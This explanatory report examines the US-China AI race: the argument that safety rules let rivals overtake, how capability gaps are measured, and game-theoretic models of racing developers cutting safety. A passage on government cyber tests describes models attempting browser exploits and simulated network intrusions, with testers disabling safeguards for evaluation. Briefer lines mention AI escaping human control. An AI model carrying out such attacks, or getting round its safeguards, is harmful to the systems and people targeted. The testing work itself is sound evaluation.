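# Keeping a safety-minded country from falling behind in AI: foreign competition and the policy responses

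## The worry about falling behind, and the terms needed to discuss it

Countries compete in artificial intelligence (AI) as they have in earlier technologies with both military and commercial uses. Governments and companies try to build the most capable systems before foreign rivals do, and to control the supplies they need. The United States and China are the main competitors. Their competition affects safety policy because a government can require its own developers to test a system, or to wait before releasing it, but has no such power over developers abroad. Many officials and company heads, especially in the United States, fear that a careful country will fall behind a less careful one.

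### Basic concepts

The competition centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading ones, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well and succeeds at practice tasks. Deployment means using the trained model to answer questions or do work. Training a frontier model uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and deployment requires more chips as more people use the model. A country short of chips may train a strong model but be unable to offer it to everyone who wants it.

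The computing power used in both stages is called compute. Specialised AI chips in data centres supply most of it by carrying out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their circuits. Because the supply chain depends on so few firms, none of them in mainland China, the US government can use export controls to limit what China buys. These are legal requirements to obtain a government licence before sending a listed product or technology abroad.

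Some developers keep their parameters secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, credited DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI with setting the world standard for open models. Once the parameters are public, a safety rule in one country has little effect on copies run in another.

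Much of the argument concerns AI systems that may be built later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far surpass them. Alignment is the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

### The argument and its two conclusions

Written out step by step, the worry about falling behind runs like this:

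1. Safety rules slow the developers whom they bind.
2. Rivals abroad work under fewer such rules.
3. Those rivals can therefore overtake, and soon enough to matter.
4. Being overtaken is worse than the risks that the rules reduce.
5. So the government should loosen the rules, or pair them with measures that protect the lead.

The first three steps are factual claims, and whether they hold depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. If a country leads by six months and its rules delay developers once, by one month, it still leads by five months. If the rules add a month's delay to every new generation of models and the rival loses no time, the lead is gone after six generations. The fourth step compares two harms, and a person can accept the first three steps and still reject it.

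The last step allows two conclusions. A government can loosen the rules so that its own developers go faster. Or it can keep the rules and guard the lead by other means, such as denying chips to the rival or protecting the secrets of domestic laboratories, so that the country stays ahead even if the rules slow its developers.

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry have preferred to loosen AI rules. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had used similar reasoning against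 SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The firm funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

The Biden administration had focused on protecting the US lead when it restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Anthropic has become a prominent advocate of this approach. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (2026), Anthropic argued that the democracies already have a large lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

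There is also a safety case for keeping a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that in a tight race both sides abandon caution, so only a country with a healthy lead has a margin for error. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed pacing, which means deliberately advancing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, but not stopping. He argued that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump in opposing even that.

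The two camps disagree over chip sales partly because they define winning differently. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military from economic victory. A government that expects a war fought with AI will guard its frontier systems closely, even from third countries that might leak them, while one that seeks economic supremacy has reason to sell widely. Sacks takes the economic view. He thinks the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he would rather Chinese AI ran on American chips than have China learn to make its own. In Anthropic's view, selling China those chips would give up the American lead.

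### Who worries about whom

Both parties in Washington share the worry about falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked at that hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on AI policy towards China, told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that AI's "biggest risk" was China surpassing the United States, according to a report on the website of Senator Banks's office (2026). Bessent also argued that staying ahead helps diplomacy, since China is willing to talk about AI only because it is behind.

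Many of those who make the argument profit from it. OpenAI, in its comments on the administration's AI plan, cited China to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer also reports that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money; one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner later founded a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Anthropic sells frontier models and gains when Chinese competitors lack chips. The argument could still be sound, but these interests are a reason to ask for evidence at each step.

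Europeans worry about both the United States and China. Europe has few developers near the frontier, so its governments depend on foreign models and chips whichever country leads. They saw that dependence when the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" limited access to American technology for countries around the world. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers that are trying to build AI independently of either superpower and outside their rivalry. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), a policy analysis from an Austrian institute that works with the country's defence ministry, rejects the label "race" in its subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", and lists "managed dependency" among its keywords. Half of the fifth step does not apply to a country in this position, because it has no lead to protect.

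### How bad would it be to be overtaken?

Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead of the United States in AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, because projects with ties to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided the risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given a political reason, telling a House committee that AI from authoritarian countries will carry authoritarianism within it whatever its individual builders want (Clark, 2025).

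Amodei's two reasons call for different remedies. If the danger is carelessness, an accident could harm every country no matter who caused it, and persuading Chinese developers to take more care would help as much as staying ahead of them. If the danger is domination, relative strength matters most, so one needs to know how a better model makes an army stronger.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects to the word "lead". One country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if China could attack American weapons through cyberspace and American systems could neither detect the attack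 nor recover from it. A higher place on a leaderboard isn't evidence of such an advantage. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews as well as AI. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but, in its passage on China, describes the same systems as obeying the state that owns them.

A large lead may also be dangerous to hold. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it dangerous. If a superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival that cares about its survival has a strong motive to stop the leader before it builds one. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report on the same danger, in which Beijing believes American companies are near AGI and moves against Taiwan or disrupts the American effort while it still can.

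Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, challenge Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives a country room to work on safety. It does so only if the leader uses the lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Aschenbrenner also had to assume that China would not attack first, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence would not produce a dictator at home. These objections are strong against racing for its own sake but weaker against Amodei's proposal, which is designed to use the lead for safety, although it too depends on a government willing to cooperate.

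### Is it a race?

Criticism of race talk predates the chip controls. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one, which they feared could help cause a race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for framings that would encourage cooperation.

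By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was making the blunter, factual claim that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He wrote this in "The most dangerous fiction", an essay that Rendall and colleagues quote. He and Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies. Evidence for this view includes China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, which is about spreading the technology through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" towards AGI. Beijing has not gathered the country's compute into one national project, which a serious state-led attempt would require. Chinese funding is also much smaller. Transformer puts the funds that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised at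 around $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Policy deliberations in Beijing are opaque, so outsiders have to infer intentions from published plans, and those inferences soon go out of date. By September 2026, superintelligence was on the two presidents' agenda.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's aims, the worry about falling behind remains. A country can overtake others without trying to win a race, if its companies build better models to sell or to run factories. His evidence weakens the strongest version of the fourth step, in which a rival state is racing for a decisive and permanent advantage. Without such a rival, being overtaken looks more like losing ground in other important technologies. It would do harm, perhaps great harm in cyber operations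 or weapons, but that harm has to be weighed against others. An article in Lawfare argues that American superiority brings marginal benefits, which do not excuse AI from the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to every other technology.

### Chronology

American policy has mixed deregulation, chip controls and talks with Beijing, sometimes within one week. Around the Shenzhen summit of November 2026 Washington imposed fresh curbs on AI chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported, and Trump spoke out against global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main dates are these:

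- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek releases R1.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan under the motto "Winning the Race".
- December 2025: Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.
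- May 2026: US and Chinese delegations discuss AI guardrails in Beijing, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.
- Mid-September 2026: Amodei's call for pacing meets Trump's reply, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"
- Late September 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping agree on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
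- 19 November 2026: In Shenzhen the two agree on "minimum guardrails", in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

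## How the gap between countries' AI is measured

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI differ. In spring 2026, DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose. US government testers put the same model eight months behind. The figures can differ this much without anyone making a mistake, because each depends on choices about which tests to run, how to combine the scores and how to convert them into time.

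### From test questions to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as competition math problems, bugs to repair in real software or security puzzles. A model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. Scores from different benchmarks can't simply be averaged, because 90% on an easy test may show less ability than 40% on a hard one.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, borrows a solution from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to judge the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI (2026) treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

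pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If capability equals difficulty, the model's chance of solving the task is one half, and it rises towards certainty as capability exceeds difficulty by more. Nobody observes θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high capability.

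The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that model i solves task j are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. The models can therefore be compared using one number each.

CAISI rates AI models' capability on a scale similar to chess ratings, on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3 to the power of 460/200). If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro's success rate is 10%, GPT-5.5's should be about 58%. On a task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5's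 rate should rise only to 99%, so most of the gap doesn't show up on easy tests.

The factor of 12.5 applies to a single task of a given difficulty. Benchmark averages differ by less, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does. These are CAISI's scores for the two models, with the widest gaps first:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
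|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% |
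| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

V4 Pro trails by more than 30 percentage points on three tests and by seven or fewer on the other six. A single capability number hides this unevenness because the one-parameter formula assumes that a stronger model's odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task, from geometry problems to server break-ins. CAISI's equal weighting of its five fields is a reasonable convention, but a government that cares mainly about cyberattacks would want to weight them differently.

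### From points to months

To convert the gap in points into a gap in time, CAISI plots the scores of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates and fits a trend line to each group. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. For this step CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and found that the American line was about eight months ahead. This matches a direct comparison, in which V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

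This conversion depends on how fast the leader is improving. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 in April 2026, the American frontier was rising by roughly 55 points a month. The same 460-point gap would have been a lag of 16 months if the frontier had risen half as fast. If it had risen twice as fast, an eight-month lag would have been a gap of 920 points, and the leader's odds on a given task would have been more than 150 times the follower's. So if progress is speeding up, the difference in what the two sides' systems can do can grow even when the lag in months stays constant.

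Epoch AI, an AI research group, uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses whole benchmarks where CAISI uses single tasks, and it adds a second parameter. The predicted score of model i on benchmark j is σ(αⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's capability. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the difficulty δⱼ is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and the slope αⱼ is how sharply scores rise around that point. A benchmark that separates similar models well therefore counts for more. The method also works when some scores are missing, which matters because few models take every test. On the ECI scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

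According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Release schedules probably explain part of that range. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new model, which is also when headlines tend to appear. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next release, as long as the leader keeps improving. A developer that is five months behind on release day and releases again six months later will be 11 months behind just before the second release.

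A shorter figure of four months often describes the gap between open-weight and closed models rather than between countries. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, but some open-weight models are American. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported the same number from Mozilla for Chinese open-weight models.

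Europe rarely appears in these comparisons. scaling01 leaves it out on the grounds that it has shown no serious interest in competing, although it has the money and the talent. Epoch's scores give some idea of its position. Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about 135, while DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier, scored 139.

### Looking back and looking forward

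All the lags given so far are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. A forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. The forward-looking gap is more useful to a government deciding whether it can wait.

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose a follower is 10 points behind, and the leader gains 20 points a year while the follower gains 12. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago (the backward-looking gap), but the follower needs ten months to reach the leader's present level (the forward-looking gap). If the follower improves faster than the leader, the forward-looking gap is shorter, and the follower will eventually overtake the leader.

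scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. From a partial set of benchmarks, its ECI score came to about 155.5. That placed it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March, for a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's best models gave about six months.

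The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score. The score's 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from that spring, the lower end matches GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and the upper end matches GPT-5.5 from late April 2026, so the data fit a lag of about three to seven months.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when Chinese laboratories would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April and which had an estimated score of 161. If the fastest-improving Chinese laboratories stayed on trend, Moonshot would reach that score 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) after 8.8 months. Both dates fall in late December 2026, a little over five months after the analysis. The slower trend for Chinese models as a group gives 11 months. Choosing the fastest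 laboratories makes the gap look shorter, since some of their recent speed may be luck. The target score is also a conversion from an index that Anthropic computes for its own models.

A forward-looking gap is a forecast that assumes whatever has driven the follower's progress will continue. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, object that this assumption fails in the case that matters to a government considering a slowdown. Some of China's progress comes from Chinese chips, talent and data, and some comes from the United States, for example through distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. If American developers slowed down, China would gain less from the United States. They would rather ask how large the gap would be during a slowdown, which can't be read from a trend line fitted to years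 of full-speed competition.

The United States has also feared a lag that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials warned that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. The earlier figures came largely from guesses about what Soviet factories could produce. Measurements of AI are more reliable, because anyone can test a model once it is public. Forecasts, and estimates of what laboratories have not yet released, rely more on guesswork, as the early missile estimates did.

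### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 has 999 points, 199 more than V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are three times as high. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, unlike developers who choose their benchmarks after training. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions help address the concern that CAISI might have an interest in finding China behind, since it works for the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls.

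Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of benchmarks can affect the apparent gap. The company reported results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with software tools, and that none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

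Independent indexes also give different results. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, and Chinese models on course to overtake American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, the Chinese and American trend lines never cross. Agentic tasks and short programming problems, two areas where Chinese developers have worked hard and done well, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The index measures everyday usefulness fairly well, but general capability less well.

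The smallest gaps are usually percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. That figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, which have no natural zero. If the top rating is about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the leading model should win about 56% of votes against its rival. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. Arena also measures which answers people prefer, so it may show little difference between two good models on ordinary questions that both answer satisfactorily.

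Percentage gaps between ordinary test scores also mislead because they must shrink as both models approach full marks, even if the leader's advantage on harder problems does not. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scores 90%, about 6% below GPT-5.5's 96%, but it gets two and a half times as many questions wrong.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports joint tests by the British and American government testing bodies, found a wide gap in cyber, one of the fields that Moonshot had left out. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws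 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that, given initial access, it could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help. For a defender, what a trailing model can do now may matter more than how far behind it is. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison reflects what those models could do for their owners, which is more than ordinary customers get.

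It also matters whether the test questions are secret, because once a benchmark is public, its tasks can end up in training data and developers can practise on similar ones. CAISI included two sets of tasks that had not circulated publicly. V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, but 34 behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test in the same field. Familiarity with the public test could explain the difference, but PortBench also involves a different kind of work, translating whole tools from one programming language to another. The gap was just as wide on the cybersecurity test, which draws on a public platform, as on PortBench, so secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

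The pattern was already visible in November 2025, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. The model scored 93% on one mathematics competition, against GPT-5's 92%, but only 40% on a cybersecurity benchmark, against GPT-5's 74%. Chinese models have come close to American ones first on short problems with a clear answer, and later on long tasks that require many steps and recovery from mistakes.

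Nearly all these figures exclude unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that day would add about 1.4 months to the forward-looking gaps above. scaling01 suspects that American labs were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026, and suggests that their longer safety testing hides perhaps another month of lead. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. Release dates are the wrong measure if the concern is what a state could do with a system before the public sees it, but outsiders rarely know any other dates.

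Capability scores also leave out cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheaper American model closest to it in ability, and found V4 Pro less expensive on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A model eight months behind the frontier can still win customers if it is cheap to run. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. People who measure the contest by whose technology the world uses, as David Sacks does, would count that as a Chinese gain even if American models are far better at the hardest problems. In a military contest, the number of copies a country can run at once would also matter, and scaling01 expects America's larger supply of modern chips to widen the practical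 gap there.

### Figures from autumn 2026

The latest estimates conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, estimated that the performance gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026 and fell to 6% that month, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its figure to about 3%, China Daily reported. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated the lag at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. But Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said Chinese models were still weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use, the skills on which CAISI found the largest differences.

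In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. This is a projection, so it does not contradict the low percentages from September and October, which describe models already on the market.

Release schedules give the projection some support. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. That would make it comparable to Kimi K3, but it is little evidence of how far the model is behind the American frontier. The company's flagship, GLM-5.5, was due the same month and may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to anonymous sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*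 (2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. If no other Chinese developer released a better model in the meantime, a gap of five months on release day would grow to 17 months just before the next release a year later. Z.AI's delay also makes it less likely that the company will match Mythos Preview by the end of December, as its earlier trend implied it would.

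## Why competition can lead developers to cut safety: the formal models

Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of AI races to work out when a developer that wants to be careful would cut safety anyway. The models come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of them look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. The numbers in the models are mostly invented, but the models are useful for showing the direction of an effect and the conditions under which it reverses.

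### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

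A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

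- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so it expects (1 − e)s.
- It can undercut the leader. To make up for its lower capability, it has to set its own safety just below s − Δ. It then wins, and expects almost s − Δ.

A rival gains by undercutting the leader if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

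If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower's expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. In both cases the leader would prefer full precautions and gives them up only to keep the follower from overtaking.

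A larger lead and lower enmity therefore both increase safety. The model measures the lead, Δ, as a fraction of the time full precautions take, so the effect of a lead in months depends on how long those precautions are. If they take a year, the eight-month American lead that CAISI estimated in spring 2026 gives a Δ of about 0.67, which is enough for full safety as long as enmity is no higher than 0.67. If they take two years, Δ is only 0.33.

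Armstrong and his co-authors also let chance decide the capabilities, drawing each team's evenly from between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. For µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
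| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams generally increases the danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams would be on their own. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. More teams then make it more likely that the winner is a strong team, which can be careful and still win.

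Surprisingly, the model's outcomes were always safest when teams had no information about capabilities, because teams that discover they are close together have a reason to cut safety. Taken at face value, this would count against publishing capability comparisons like those CAISI and Epoch AI produce.

### Luck, safer technology and frustrated followers

In that first model, the state with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose performance is better by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If k is 0.2, the better performer wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and almost always when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

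Luck also changes how information affects safety. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and take more care, or that they are close and cut corners. The first effect is larger in all but very decisive races, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own. It is hard to say whether AI is a very decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an old one, which describes much of frontier AI but not the research breakthroughs. They also cite the Manhattan Project as an example of what can follow from misjudging a rival. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

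The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Two results of the simpler model don't always hold in this one.

Research that makes the technology safer can make a disaster more likely overall. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both hold it back until they have mastered it. Cutting that chance from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the total risk, because both states start deploying versions they have not yet mastered. Once the chance is below 17%, further improvements reduce the total risk.

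The other concerns the size of the lead. A follower with high enmity and a reasonable chance of success may gamble on an immature system because it expects no better opportunity later. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely and would take more care. A follower that is hopelessly behind doesn't gamble either. So between rivals with high enmity, a moderate lead can be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect described in its title.

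That complicates the case for holding a rival back. A measure that moves a hostile rival from level with the leader to slightly behind could make it more reckless, while one that puts the frontier out of its reach could make it less reckless. Stafford and colleagues caution against using the model to decide which country to help or hinder. Their firmest result is that lower enmity never increases the risk.

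### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who say a country must not slow down usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint unless the other races. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

One small model can produce both games, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) showed in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose to develop AGI at a careful pace or to accelerate. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

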